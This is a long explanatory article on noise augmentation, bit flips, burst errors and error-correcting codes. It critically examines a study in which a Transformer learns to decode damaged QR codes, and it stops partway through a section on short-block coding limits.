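# Training neural networks on corrupted inputs to resist bit flips and burst errors

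## What are bit flips and burst errors, and how is a network trained on them?

Training on corrupted inputs is a way to make a neural network tolerate damaged data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the program runs on an example, and an algorithm compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. To train on corrupted inputs, an engineer deliberately damages the examples but keeps the right answers unchanged, so that the network learns to produce the correct output from a damaged input.

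Training on corrupted inputs is an old, general method that people have used on images, speech and text. When the input is a string of bits, the damage can be counted exactly, and engineers already have another way to repair it, the error-correcting code. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (Yoda, Kawamoto and Kera, 2025) combines the two approaches by training a network to read damaged QR codes.

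### Flips, bursts and erasures

A bit flip occurs when the receiver reads a 0 as a 1, or a 1 as a 0, without knowing which position is wrong. On a disk, for example, a patch of magnetic material may reverse by itself, or background noise may make the reading circuit report the wrong value. A burst error damages a run or patch of neighbouring bits together, and can be caused by a scratch or radio static. An erasure is a lost bit or symbol whose position the receiver knows, which makes it much easier to correct than an error at an unknown position.

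The word "safe" takes 32 bits in ASCII, the standard numbering of English letters and punctuation, which stores each letter in one eight-bit byte. The table shows the word intact, then with four scattered flips, then with a burst that inverts four bits in a row. The wrong bits are in bold.

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 | Reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 01110011 | 01100001 | 01100110 | 01100101 | safe |
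| Scattered flips | 01110**1**11 | 0110**1**001 | 0110**1**110 | 0110010**0** | wind |
| Burst | 01110011 | 0110**1110** | 01100110 | 01100101 | snfe |

The scattered flips and the burst each change four of the 32 bits, but the flips corrupt every letter while the burst corrupts only one. The flips here were chosen to spell a word; random flips would usually produce gibberish. If the burst had started two bits later, it would have corrupted both the second and third bytes.

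A burst error can leave some of the bits in its area unchanged. Yoda and colleagues create bursts by choosing a random three-by-three square of cells in the QR code and setting all nine to 1. Cells that were already 1 stay correct, so if 0s and 1s are equally common, each burst changes 4.5 bits on average.

### Two models of a noisy channel

In engineering, a channel is anything that carries data from one place or time to another, including a disk. Engineers need a rule for producing errors when they test a decoder or create corrupted training data.

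The simplest rule is the binary symmetric channel, in which every bit flips independently with the same probability *f*. The channel has no memory, so an error at one position doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* uses a bad disk drive with *f* = 0.1 as its running example, so one bit in ten comes back wrong.

Real channels often have memory. E. N. Gilbert observed in *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel* (1960) that radio static and electrical switching group errors into bursts, which independent coin tosses do not imitate. Gilbert instead modeled a channel that switches at random between a good state and a bad one. In that first version, which *An efficient algorithm for the entropy rate of a hidden Markov model* (2014) still uses, the good state makes no errors. The version now known as the Gilbert–Elliott channel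 allows flips in both states, rarely in the good one and often in the bad one.

The Technical University of Munich's teaching site works through a case in LNTwww's *Burst Error Channels*. The good state flips 1% of bits and the bad state 40%. After each bit, a channel in the good state has a 1% chance of turning bad, and a channel in the bad state has a 10% chance of recovering. Quiet stretches therefore last 100 bits on average and noisy ones 10, which puts the channel in the bad state one eleventh of the time. The overall flip rate is

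(10/11) × 0.01 + (1/11) × 0.4 = 1/22 ≈ 4.55%.

A binary symmetric channel with a 4.55% error rate produces as many wrong bits in the long run as the bursty channel, but it spreads them over more bytes. In these models, about 31% of bytes contain at least one error on the symmetric channel, compared with about 19% on the bursty one. Channels with the same average error rate can therefore pose different problems, both for a code and for a network trained on one of them.

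### How a code repairs errors

A receiver that gets "wind" cannot tell that anything went wrong, because any string of letters might have been the message. An error-correcting code adds redundancy. The sender transmits more bits than the message needs, following a rule the receiver also knows, and the receiver can detect errors by checking whether the bits break the rule. The block of bits that the code produces from a message is called a codeword.

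The three-fold repetition code is the plainest example. The sender transmits 000 for every 0 and 111 for every 1, and the receiver takes a majority vote on each triple. If 010 arrives, the vote gives 0 and the error is gone. If two of the three copies flip, the vote goes the wrong way. The chance of two or three flips in one triple is

3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³,

which comes to 0.028 when *f* = 0.1. The code has cut the errors from 10% to about 3%, and it has tripled the number of bits to send. Going further this way is expensive: MacKay puts the number of copies needed for a saleable disk, with one error in 10¹⁵ bits, at about 60. The code is also weak against bursts, because two neighbouring flips are enough to defeat it when they fall in the same triple.

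Erasures are easier to correct than flips. If the receiver knows that two of the three copies are missing, the third still gives the answer. According to the Error Correction Zoo's *Repetition code*, an *n*-fold repetition code corrects (*n* − 1)/2 flips but *n* − 1 erasures.

Repetition is one case of a more general idea, which Hamming (1950) described in terms of distance in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, "safe" and "wind" in the table are at distance four. If every pair of codewords in a code differs in at least three positions, a single flip leaves the received string one step from the true codeword and at least two steps from any other, so the receiver can correct the error by picking the nearest codeword. A code with a minimum distance of five can correct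 two flips. The largest number of errors that a code with minimum distance *d* can always correct is (*d* − 1)/2, rounded down, which is called the guaranteed correction radius.

Hamming also showed how to get a distance of three far more cheaply than by repetition, with check symbols: extra symbols that the sender computes from the message. His seven-bit code carries four message bits, and the bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 are checks. The sender chooses the check bits so that the number of 1s is even in each of these groups of positions:

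- 1, 3, 5 and 7
- 2, 3, 6 and 7
- 4, 5, 6 and 7

In Hamming's own example, flipping the fifth bit of the codeword 0111100 gives 0111000. The first and third groups now each hold an odd number of 1s, and the second holds an even number. Writing 1 for each odd group and 0 for each even one, from the last group to the first, gives 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the error. Both codes repair one flip per block, but using seven bits to send four is much more efficient than using three to send one.

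A Reed–Solomon code, used in QR codes, compact discs and Blu-ray discs, uses check symbols to protect whole bytes. It treats each byte as a single unit with 256 possible values and repairs a damaged byte by replacing it. Whether the repair succeeds therefore depends on how many bytes are damaged, regardless of whether each has one wrong bit or eight.

A popular Reed-Solomon code adds 32 check bytes to 223 message bytes, making a codeword of 255. It can correct any 16 wrong bytes, or any 32 if the receiver knows which bytes are damaged, according to the Open University's *Reed-Solomon codes and error correction continued*. The limit is lower when the locations are unknown because the decoder must use part of the check information to find the errors. Sixteen bytes hold 128 bits, so the code can correct 128 flips if they all fall within 16 bytes, but it isn't guaranteed to correct 17 flips in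 17 different bytes. The longest burst it can correct regardless of position is 121 bits, because a burst that starts in the middle of a byte can spill into an extra one.

Such a code handles scattered flips poorly. At a flip rate of 10%, a byte is undamaged only if all eight of its bits are, and LNTwww's *Error Probability and Application Areas* gives the chance of this as 0.9⁸, or about 43%. About 145 bytes of a 255-byte codeword would then be damaged, but the code can correct at most 16.

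Blu-ray discs store control bytes at regular intervals, with 38 bytes of user data between one and the next. If two control bytes in a row are corrupt, the data between them is probably corrupt too. The decoder then treats those data bytes as erasures, meaning errors at known positions, and can repair twice as many of them as it could if their positions were unknown.

### Noise augmentation, step by step

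These codes don't involve learning, because a person designed the rule and the decoder follows it. A network isn't given the rule and has to learn something that does the same job from examples. Noise augmentation trains the network in a loop, adding random damage to the training inputs while keeping the correct outputs.

1. Draw a clean example: an input *x* and its correct output *y*.
2. Draw a damage pattern *z*, a string as long as *x* with a 1 at every position to flip and a 0 elsewhere.
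3. Apply the pattern to the input. The result, written *x* ⊕ *z*, is *x* with the marked bits inverted.
4. Run the network on the damaged input and compare its output with *y*.
5. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference.
6. Repeat with new examples, and with fresh damage whenever an old example comes round again.

Let *f*_θ be the network with weights θ, and let *L* be the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. Training adjusts θ to make the average of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* ⊕ *z*), *y*) small over both examples and damage patterns, which is why step 6 uses fresh damage. A block of 64 bits has about 75 million different patterns of six flips, and a network trained on only one of them per message could memorise it.

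Vincent and colleagues gave an early statement of the idea in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and theirs had to reproduce the clean input from a partly destroyed copy. Fleuret's lecture code in *Denoising autoencoders* differs from ordinary training by one extra line, which corrupts the input. The code still uses the original input to compute the loss.

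In *Semantic Ordered Statistics Decoding*, Yue, Vucetic and Li (2026) applied the loop to text. They cut English sentences into short groups of bytes, picked one group, flipped each of its bits with probability 0.1 and left the earlier groups clean as context. For each damaged byte, the network assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible values, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true value. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

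The engineer has to choose the damage rate for the training loop and whether it stays fixed or varies from example to example. The damage can be independent flips, runs of neighbouring bits, square patches, or a mixture. The engineer also decides what share of examples to leave undamaged. At a flip rate of 10%, a group of eight bytes has an average of 6.4 flipped bits, and only about one group in 850 has none, so a network that should also work on clean data may need clean examples put in deliberately.

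Two other problems have similar names. One is wrong labels in the training data, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog". Noise augmentation instead corrupts the input and depends on the label being right. The other is bit flips in the memory that holds a network's weights. These change the network itself, so they can affect how it processes every later input. In the usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Training on corrupted inputs is not designed to protect against flips in the weights.

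### Measuring success

The bit error rate is the share of bits that are wrong, and engineers quote it for both the channel and the decoder's output. The block error rate is the share of whole messages decoded with at least one mistake, and it can be much higher than the bit error rate. If each decoded bit is independently wrong with probability *p*, a message of *n* bits contains a mistake with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the repetition code's bit error rate of 2.8%, 18% of seven-bit messages and 94% of hundred-bit messages therefore contain a mistake.

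Exact-match success counts successes instead of failures. It is the share of outputs that match the correct text character for character. Yoda and colleagues score their QR decoder this way. Under this measure, "snfe" for "safe" is as much a failure as a string of nonsense. A confident wrong answer and a refusal to answer also score the same, though the difference matters to someone about to open a web address.

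Clean accuracy is accuracy on undamaged inputs. It should accompany any accuracy figure for corrupted inputs, because a network can improve on those but become less accurate on undamaged ones, which may be most of the inputs it receives.

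## What happened when a Transformer was trained on damaged QR codes?

Earlier neural networks for QR codes helped a camera find the code or sharpen a blurred one, and left the decoding to ordinary software. Yoda and colleagues trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do the decoding. They believe nobody had trained a neural network to do this before. The Transformer received the code as a string of bits and had to output the text stored in it.

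The Transformer could read some codes that were too damaged for an ordinary QR reader, even when it had been trained only on clean ones. Training on damaged codes improved it further. In both cases it barely used the check bytes, the part of a QR code meant for repairing errors.

### Inside a QR code

The Japanese company Denso Wave developed the QR code in 1994. The code is a square grid of black and white cells called modules, each holding one bit. It comes in 40 sizes, called versions. Yoda and colleagues used only versions 1, 2 and 3, which have 21, 25 and 29 modules on each side.

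Some modules carry no data. The large squares in three of the corners, for example, help a camera locate the code. The remaining modules form the encoding region, which in version 3 has 597 bits:

- 560 bits hold 70 bytes, some with the message and some with check symbols.
- 30 bits hold two copies of the format information, which a reader needs before it can decode anything else.
- 7 bits are left over, and readers ignore them.

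The person making the QR code chooses one of four error correction levels: L, M, Q or H, from weakest to strongest. A higher level uses more of the bytes for checks and leaves fewer for the message. A version 3 code has 55 data bytes and 15 check bytes at level L, and 26 data bytes and 44 check bytes at level H. The check bytes come from a Reed–Solomon code, so 15 of them can repair any seven wrong bytes.

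The format information records the correction level and the mask. A mask is a fixed pattern of modules to invert, which breaks up large patches of one colour that would make the code harder for a camera to read. The standard defines eight masks, including mask 0, which inverts every other module in a chessboard pattern. The software that makes the code normally tries all eight, scores the results and keeps the best one. The reader undoes the mask before decoding. A mistake in the format information would make the rest of the code decode incorrectly, so these few bits have their own error-correcting code. It can correct up to three flips in each copy of the format information, and the reader needs only one good copy.

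Most website names are much too short to fill a version 3 code. One of the test names, "mobil-isc.de", needs 96 bits for its 12 characters and 12 bits for a header that gives the type of text and its length. A short end marker brings the total to 14 bytes. The other 41 data bytes hold padding, which consists of two fixed bytes that alternate. Damage to the padding leaves the name intact, which greatly affects how to interpret the results below.

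### Setting up the network

Yoda and colleagues took their texts from Tranco, a public ranking of popular website names. They made 500,000 QR codes for training and 1,000 for testing, and no name appeared in both sets. They used a standard Transformer with six encoder layers, which process the bits, and six decoder layers, which write the text piece by piece. Each piece depends on the input and the pieces before it. They trained the network for ten passes through the training codes.

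A Transformer takes a sequence, so the team had to turn the square grid of modules into a line. They tried four orderings, which gave success rates from 90.2% to 95.5%, and kept the best one. It most closely follows the path the QR standard uses to place its bytes, a vertical zigzag through bands two modules wide. The second-best ordering scored 93.9%, and with 1,000 test codes, the difference between the two could be due to chance.

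Every network in the main experiments used codes of only one version, correction level and mask. The team settled on a single mask after an early failure, when they let the software choose masks in the normal way and average success fell to 68.3%. The software's scoring rule had picked mask 1 for 60.6% of the training codes, mask 4 for 29.1%, and each of the others for between 1% and 3%. The network read 92.8% of codes with mask 1 and 90.9% with mask 4, but only 49% to 69% of codes with any other mask.

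The 68.3% success rate is lower than the network would achieve in use, because the test contained equal numbers of all eight masks. Weighting each mask by its share of the training codes gives a rate of about 89%, which is still clearly lower than the rate for a network trained for one mask.

The problem also has an easy fix, since a reader could first recognise the mask and then pass the code to a network trained for it. Yoda and colleagues trained another Transformer to recognise the mask, using 100,000 codes for each of the eight masks, and it identified the mask correctly in all 8,000 test codes. However, they treated the mask as known and didn't test a reader that combined the two steps.

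They also assumed that earlier software had found the code and read every module off the image. Their results therefore cover wrong bits in a perfectly aligned grid, but not blur, glare or bad camera angles.

### Success on undamaged codes

At level L, the networks decoded an average of 98.3% of undamaged version 1 codes, 94.8% of version 2 codes and 93.9% of version 3 codes. Each average covers eight networks, one for each mask. The individual version 3 networks decoded between 90.8% and 95.6%.

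This accuracy is impressive for a program that learned the format from examples alone, but poor for a QR reader. An ordinary decoder always returns the right text when it receives the right bits, while these networks got about one in 16 undamaged version 3 codes wrong. Any gain on damaged codes has to make up for those errors.

### Success on damaged codes

The damage tests used version 3 codes at level L with mask 0. Yoda and colleagues created flips by inverting randomly chosen bits, and bursts by adding three-by-three squares of 1s. A 1 is a black module, so each burst looks like a small blot of ink. All the damage fell inside the encoding region.

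The researchers compared the network with pyzbar, a Python version of the widely used open-source reader ZBar, and with a formula they derived for how often standard error correction succeeds after a given number of random flips. The formula doesn't cover bursts, so the only comparison for those is with pyzbar.

The network trained on clean codes did better than both benchmarks on codes with more than nine flips, and better than pyzbar on codes with more than four bursts.

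The ordinary reader keeps working until there are five bursts, which change about 22 bits, more than twice as many as ten flips. It can tolerate more wrong bits in bursts because the limit of any Reed–Solomon code depends on the number of wrong bytes, and a burst usually affects fewer bytes than scattered flips do. A byte usually occupies a block two modules wide and four tall, so a three-by-three burst touches between two and four bytes, while the same number of wrong bits scattered at random would usually fall in four or five.

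Beating the formula at ten flips is easier than it sounds, because the formula gives standard decoding a success rate of only about 8% there. Standard decoding always corrects seven flips in these codes, since seven flips can damage at most seven bytes. Beyond that its success rate drops sharply, to about 24% at nine flips.

A simple reader could copy out the text bits without repairing them and ignore the padding and check bytes. It would read a 12-character name correctly whenever all the flips missed the 108 bits that hold the name and its header. That happens about 16% of the time with nine flips and 13% with ten. This reader would do worse than the standard decoder at nine flips and better at ten, which is also where the Transformer overtakes the standard decoder. The match isn't exact, because the simple reader would do worse on longer names and better on shorter ones. But a network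 could overtake the standard decoder at this point without correcting any wrong letters.

The results on heavier damage and the gain from noise augmentation are better evidence of whether the network can repair text. Yoda and colleagues trained a second network on codes with both flips and bursts, and they describe its improvement as significant for both kinds of damage. They show the gain as curves, without a table of values.

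The paper also doesn't give the number of bit flips or bursts in each training code, the mix of the two, or the share of codes left clean. Without those details, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly or tell whether the network was tested on more damage than it was trained on. The test codes had the same two kinds of damage as the training codes, so the result doesn't show how the network would handle other kinds, such as a long scratch.

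The augmented network could have improved in at least two ways. It may have learned to work out damaged letters from the letters around them, which is how Yoda and colleagues tend to explain the Transformer's robustness in general. Or it may have learned something simpler, to tolerate flips in the padding, which could cause errors in a network trained only on perfect padding. Testing it on damaged codes containing random letters would help to distinguish these explanations, because random letters can't be worked out from their neighbours. The team tested random letters only in undamaged codes.

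They also measured how close the outputs came to the right text. To compute a similarity score, they counted the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer string and subtracted the result from 1. For example, "Transformey" scores 0.91 against "Transformer". After 20 flips or ten bursts, a large share of outputs scored above 0.8, and augmentation raised the scores substantially.

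With 20 flips, the crude reader would get about three letters of a 12-character name wrong and score about 0.76. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that the network trained on clean codes was repairing damage. The rise after augmentation is better evidence that the network learned something from training on damage.

### Which bits the network used

Yoda and colleagues next took version 2 codes at level L and put all the flips in either the data bytes or the check bytes. Flips in the data bytes cut the success rate sharply, but even 20 flips in the check bytes had little effect. The network trained on damaged codes showed the same pattern.

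Such a code has ten check bytes, or 80 bits, so 20 flips invert a quarter of those bits and usually damage about nine of the ten bytes. An ordinary decoder can repair at most five wrong bytes with ten check bytes, so it would fail even though the text was intact, while the Transformer would read the text easily. Some of the network's advantage under heavy damage comes from codes like this, where it is better to ignore the check bytes.

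The drawback of that policy appears at the higher correction levels. The team trained networks on version 2 codes at all four levels, using the same website names each time. The table gives the number of data and check bytes at each level. The last column gives the average number of bits in the whole code that change when one character of the text changes.

| Level | Data bytes | Check bytes | Bits changed by one new character |
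|---|---|---|---|
| L | 34 | 10 | 43.4 |
| M | 28 | 16 | 66.7 |
| Q | 22 | 22 | 90.2 |
| H | 16 | 28 | 115.4 |

Pyzbar's success on damaged codes varied greatly with the error-correction level, as expected, but the Transformers performed almost identically at all four levels. A version 2 code has the same number of bits at every level, and a given name takes up the same number of them, so a random flip is equally likely to hit the name at any level. A decoder that uses only the name's bits therefore gains nothing from the extra check bytes.

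Those check bytes contain a lot of information. Changing one character alters only two or three data bits on average, and nearly all the other changes in the last column are in the check bytes. At level H, two names that differ by one letter produce codes that differ in about 115 places, but the network relied on only two or three of them.

When a network trains on clean codes, learning to use the check bytes doesn't improve its answers, because the data bytes already give the whole answer. In damaged codes, the check bytes could settle which letter is right, but the network still didn't learn to use them when trained on such codes. Yoda and colleagues didn't examine the network's internals to find out why. One likely obstacle is that each check bit depends on whether a large set of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and Transformers have trouble learning such functions from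 examples.

Part of the study's original purpose was to test whether a Transformer has more trouble learning a function that is more sensitive, meaning that small changes to the input more often change the answer. The team chose QR decoding as a task of medium sensitivity, between image classification, where a small change should rarely alter the answer, and arithmetic, where changing one digit usually does. The correction level was supposed to adjust that sensitivity. But if all four networks ignored the check bytes, they learned nearly the same task, so their equal scores can't show whether sensitivity makes learning harder.

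Version 3 would have been a worse choice for this comparison. In a version 3 code, one new character changes 62.1 bits at level L and 106.5 at level M, but only 74.3 at Q and 92.1 at H. At Q and H, the data is split into two blocks with separate check bytes, so a change in one block doesn't affect the check bytes of the other.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar text

When a code has too many errors, pyzbar returns nothing, as it did for every code with 20 flips. The Transformer always outputs an answer, and many of its wrong answers look like real website names. The table shows some of these, and its last column counts the bits that differ between the right character and the wrong one in the standard eight-bit encoding.

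| Text in the code | Network's output | Damage | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| doggettinc.com | doggetting.com | none | 1 |
| elalmanaque.com | elalmanique.com | none | 1 |
| dtv2009.gov | dtv2008.gov | none | 1 |
| delicom.global | dedicom.global | 20 flips | 1 |
| fiameupstrerm.site | fiameupstream.site | none | 3 |
| acrfreedoz.io | acrfreedom.io | none | 4 |

In the first three rows, the network misread a perfect code, each time choosing a character that differed from the right one by one bit. Yoda and colleagues attribute "doggetting" to the network's tendency to complete English words. That tendency probably decided the result, but only one data bit counted against the wrong character. The check bytes would have ruled out the mistake, because those for the two names differ in about 60 places.

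The last two rows come from a test with deliberately misspelled words, and they show a stronger tendency to produce real words. To turn "freedoz" into "freedom", the network had to change four bits that had all arrived correctly. It left "acr", a misspelling of "act" in the same name, unchanged.

The misspelled names made up one of eight test sets that Yoda and colleagues built to see how the network handled unfamiliar text. Each set had 5,000 undamaged version 3 codes. Most of the names had two words and a common ending such as ".com" or ".org".

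| Type of text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| English words | 99.5% |
| German words | 97.1% |
| Swahili words | 96.6% |
| English words with their letters shuffled | 95.3% |
| Random letters | 94.4% |
| English words with one wrong letter | 88.1% |
| English words with digits for letters, such as "c4t" | 72.5% |
| Two English words with no ending | 3.0% |

The 94.4% result on random letters is the best evidence that the network decodes. A random string has no words to guess, so the network must have got nearly every letter from the bits. On English text, using the patterns of English adds about five percentage points.

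The English patterns the network learned also cause errors when a text is almost English. The network did worse on misspelled words than on random letters, even though misspelled words contain more familiar patterns. A string like "freedoz" is close enough to a common word for the network to change it to that word, but a random string usually isn't. This is a problem for website addresses, since many real names are deliberate misspellings of ordinary words.

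Two of the low scores have simpler causes. Digits are rarer than letters in the training names, which may explain the trouble with "c4t". The network scored 3.0% on names without endings because every training name had one, so it usually added an ending, writing something like "pianofox.com" for "pianofox". An ordinary QR reader can return any text, including a phone number or a line of Swahili poetry.

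### Later work

Yoda and colleagues posted the paper on 25 June 2025, and ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, lists it in its programme. No revised version or replication seems to have appeared since. The results therefore come from one team's experiments, apparently with a single training run for each setting.

*QRNet* (2026) is a more recent system for spotting malicious QR codes from the image alone, without decoding them. As part of its training, an autoencoder learned to redraw QR codes. To check the results, the researchers ran them through a decoder, which could read all but 71 of the 29,989 codes that had been readable before redrawing.

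The codes in that test were undamaged, so it didn't measure repair. It does suggest that a network trained on damaged codes could redraw the grid as well as it can and leave the reading to an ordinary decoder. The decoder could still use the check bytes to detect and correct errors, so a code that was beyond repair would usually produce no answer instead of a believable wrong one.

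## What does it mean to decode beyond the error-correction limit?

Yoda and colleagues write that their Transformer can decode QR codes "even beyond the theoretical error-correction limit". Coding theory has several limits, and some are easy to exceed. The paper uses the success rate of the standard decoding method, which depends on the guaranteed correction radius. Decoders that involve no learning can also exceed this limit.

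Three other limits are much harder to beat: maximum-likelihood decoding, Shannon's channel capacity, and a version of capacity for short messages. The paper does not show the network beating any of them.

### The guaranteed correction radius

The main damage tests used version 3 codes at level L, which hold 70 bytes, 15 of them check bytes. Any two codewords differ in at least 16 bytes, so a decoder can always correct up to seven wrong bytes.

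No decoder can raise that guarantee to eight. Two codewords can differ in exactly 16 bytes, and a string can match the first in eight of those bytes, the second in the other eight, and both everywhere else. That string differs from each codeword in eight bytes, so whichever one the decoder picks, it will be wrong if the sender chose the other.

A decoder can still repair many patterns of eight or more wrong bytes, because most badly damaged codewords are still closer to the original than to any other codeword. Standard QR readers don't attempt this and instead use bounded-distance decoding. As *Sphere Packing and Shannon's Theorem*, a chapter of lecture notes, describes it, the decoder outputs a codeword if it is the only one within a fixed distance of the received string, and otherwise declares a failure.

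Only about one in 16 billion strings of 70 bytes lies within seven bytes of a codeword, and so inside one of these spheres. A badly damaged code therefore almost always lands outside every sphere, so an ordinary reader returns nothing instead of a wrong address.

List decoding goes past the radius by searching a larger one and returning every codeword within it. A survey column, *The Computational Complexity*, counts list decoding among the main advances in coding theory because it corrects many more worst-case errors than half the minimum distance allows. For this QR code, the standard list-decoding algorithm for Reed–Solomon codes would handle only eight wrong bytes instead of seven. That would still be decoding beyond the limit, and it would not need a neural network or any knowledge of website names.

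### Deriving the success formula

The guaranteed radius is measured in wrong bytes and the tests in flipped bits, so to compare them, Yoda and colleagues worked out how often a given number of random flips damages more bytes than the standard decoder can repair.

If *m* of the 560 bits in the 70 bytes flip at random, there are C(560, *m*) equally likely sets of flipped bits, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The decoder succeeds whenever the flips fall in seven or fewer bytes.

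To count the sets that touch exactly *k* bytes, first choose the bytes, which can happen in C(70, *k*) ways. Then place the *m* flips among the 8*k* bits of those bytes so that every byte gets at least one. There are C(8*k*, *m*) placements in total, but some leave a byte clean. Subtracting the placements that miss each byte in turn removes some placements twice, namely those that miss two bytes, so these have to be added back, and so on. The result is

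*S*(*k*, *m*) = Σ (−1)ʲ C(*k*, *j*) C(8(*k* − *j*), *m*), summed over *j* from 0 to *k*.

The success rate is then

Σ C(70, *k*) *S*(*k*, *m*) / C(560, *m*), summed over *k* up to 7.

Small cases don't need the full formula. With eight flips, the decoder fails only if every flip hits a different byte. The first flip can go anywhere. The second has 559 bits left to land on, and 552 of them are in other bytes. The third has 558, of which 544 are in untouched bytes. Continuing to the eighth flip gives

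(552/559) × (544/558) × … × (504/553) ≈ 0.694,

so the decoder succeeds about 31% of the time.

Nine flips cause decoding to fail if they hit nine different bytes, which happens 62.4% of the time, or eight different bytes with one hit twice, which happens 31.7% of the time. Decoding succeeds the remaining 5.9% of the time.

In the tests, the flips could also land on the other 37 bits of the encoding region, where they usually do no harm. Yoda and colleagues therefore average over the number of flips that fall inside the bytes, which makes a large difference just beyond the radius.

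| Flips | Success if all flips hit the 70 bytes | Success if flips fall anywhere in the encoding region |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 31% | 59% |
| 9 | 6% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8% |

The last column is the paper's "theoretical" curve. It gives the exact success rate of one decoder under one kind of damage, so a different decoder can have a higher success rate without contradicting any theorem.

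### Checking the formula

One term of the formula is wrong. The reader needs at least one of the two copies of the format information to have three flips or fewer. Yoda and colleagues calculate the chance of this by listing the ways to divide the format flips between the two copies and treating each division as equally likely. Eight flips can be divided in nine ways, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, and the reader fails only when each copy has four. Their formula therefore gives a failure rate of 1 in 9, or 11%.

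But random flips produce an even split much more often than a lopsided one, just as eight coin tosses give four heads more often than none. Counting the actual bit positions gives a failure rate of 32%.

The mistake has little effect here. Seven or fewer flips in the format bits can't ruin both copies, and the formula is correct for those cases. Even with 20 flips in the whole encoding region, the chance that eight or more land in the 30 format bits is about one in a million.

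The formula also assumes that a code can repair half as many wrong bytes as it has check bytes, rounded down. For some small QR codes, the limit in the standard is lower. Under ISO/IEC (2015), the number of erasures plus twice the number of errors must not exceed the number of check bytes minus a reserve. The reserve is zero for most codes, but the smallest ones set aside up to three check bytes to detect errors instead of correcting them.

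| Version and level | Check bytes | Half, rounded down | Repairs in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-L | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 1-M | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 2-L | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 3-L | 15 | 7 | 7 |

Leaving some error-correction capacity unused protects against misreading. A reader of 2-L QR codes that repairs up to four bytes accepts about one random string in two billion as a damaged codeword, compared with about one in a million if it repaired up to five.

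For 1-L, 1-M and 2-L codes, the formula overstates by one the number of errors a standard reader can repair. The comparison with the Transformer used 3-L codes, which hold only one of their 15 check bytes in reserve. This doesn't reduce the number of errors a reader can repair, because 14 check bytes can repair seven errors, the same as 15.

The paper's appendix also says that codes from version 3 upwards split their data into two or more blocks, but under the standard, version 3 codes do so only at levels Q and H. The formula is therefore right to treat the 70 bytes of a 3-L code as one block. It would be wrong for 3-Q, whose 36 check bytes are divided between two blocks of 35 bytes. A reader can correct up to nine damaged bytes in each block, so ten in one block would make decoding fail, even though the formula allows 18 across the whole code.

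### Maximum-likelihood decoding

A maximum-likelihood decoder compares the received string with every codeword and picks the one most likely to have produced it. On a binary symmetric channel with flip probability *f*, a codeword of *n* bits that differs from the received string in *d* places would have produced it with probability

*f*ᵈ(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.

When *f* is below one half, this probability is largest for the codeword that differs from the received word in the fewest bits. The decoder therefore picks the nearest codeword, however far away it is, and never reports a failure.

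If all messages are equally likely, no decoder can have a lower block error rate than the maximum-likelihood decoder, which picks the message most likely to be correct for every received string. A neural network can do better only when some messages are more likely than others and the network has learned which ones.

The gap between standard and maximum-likelihood decoding is large for a QR code, mainly because the standard decoder counts bytes and treats a byte with one wrong bit as completely wrong. We can roughly estimate the gap by counting the damage patterns that the checks can tell apart. The 15 check bytes have 120 bits, so testing a received string against the code's rules has 2¹²⁰ possible results, and the checks can't separate damage patterns that give the same result.

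There are about 2¹¹⁶ ways to flip 19 of the 560 bits and about 2¹²¹ ways to flip 20. If the code spreads these patterns evenly over the results, as a randomly chosen code would, a pattern of 19 flips usually has a result to itself, while a pattern of 20 shares its result with about two others. On this estimate, a maximum-likelihood decoder would repair about 96% of patterns with 19 flips, 40% of those with 20 and almost none with 21. The standard decoder repairs 31% of patterns with eight flips.

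A maximum-likelihood decoder can't feasibly compare codewords one at a time, since a 3-L code has 2⁴⁴⁰ of them. MacKay (1999) notes that maximum-likelihood decoding is NP-complete for linear codes in general, so no known method is fast for all of them. Bounded-distance decoding is popular because it is fast, but it fails on many errors that could in principle be corrected. A network could therefore beat the QR study's limit just by being a better decoder, but the study's network made little use of the check bytes, so it can't have done it that way.

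### Shannon capacity

The capacity of a channel is the largest share of transmitted bits that can carry message data while the error rate goes to zero as the blocks get longer. For a binary symmetric channel it equals 1 − H(*f*), where

H(*f*) = −*f* log₂ *f* − (1 − *f*) log₂(1 − *f*).

The formula comes from counting patterns of flipped bits. In a long block of *N* bits, about *fN* will flip, and MacKay's textbook shows that this can happen in roughly 2 to the power *N*·H(*f*) ways. Each codeword therefore needs about that many received strings to itself. There are only 2ᴺ strings, so there is room for about 2 to the power *N*(1 − H(*f*)) codewords.

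Twenty flips among 597 bits is a flip rate of 3.35%, which gives a capacity of 0.788. The 3-L code uses 55 of its 70 bytes for data, a rate of 0.786, so the hardest flip test in the paper is almost exactly at capacity for this code. If the network had read most codes holding random data at a much higher flip rate, something would have been wrong with the experiment.

Capacity describes what happens on average over very long blocks. A decoder can still succeed occasionally above that limit, or even frequently when close to it, and it may fail just below the limit on a block as short as a QR code.

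### The limit for short blocks

Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, worked out how far short blocks fall below capacity. No exact formula exists, so they proved upper and lower bounds on the best possible code. In an example with an 11% flip rate, the bounds are only three or four bits of message apart. Both lie close to a simple expression called the normal approximation:

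best rate ≈ capacity − √(*V*/*n*) · Q⁻¹(ε).

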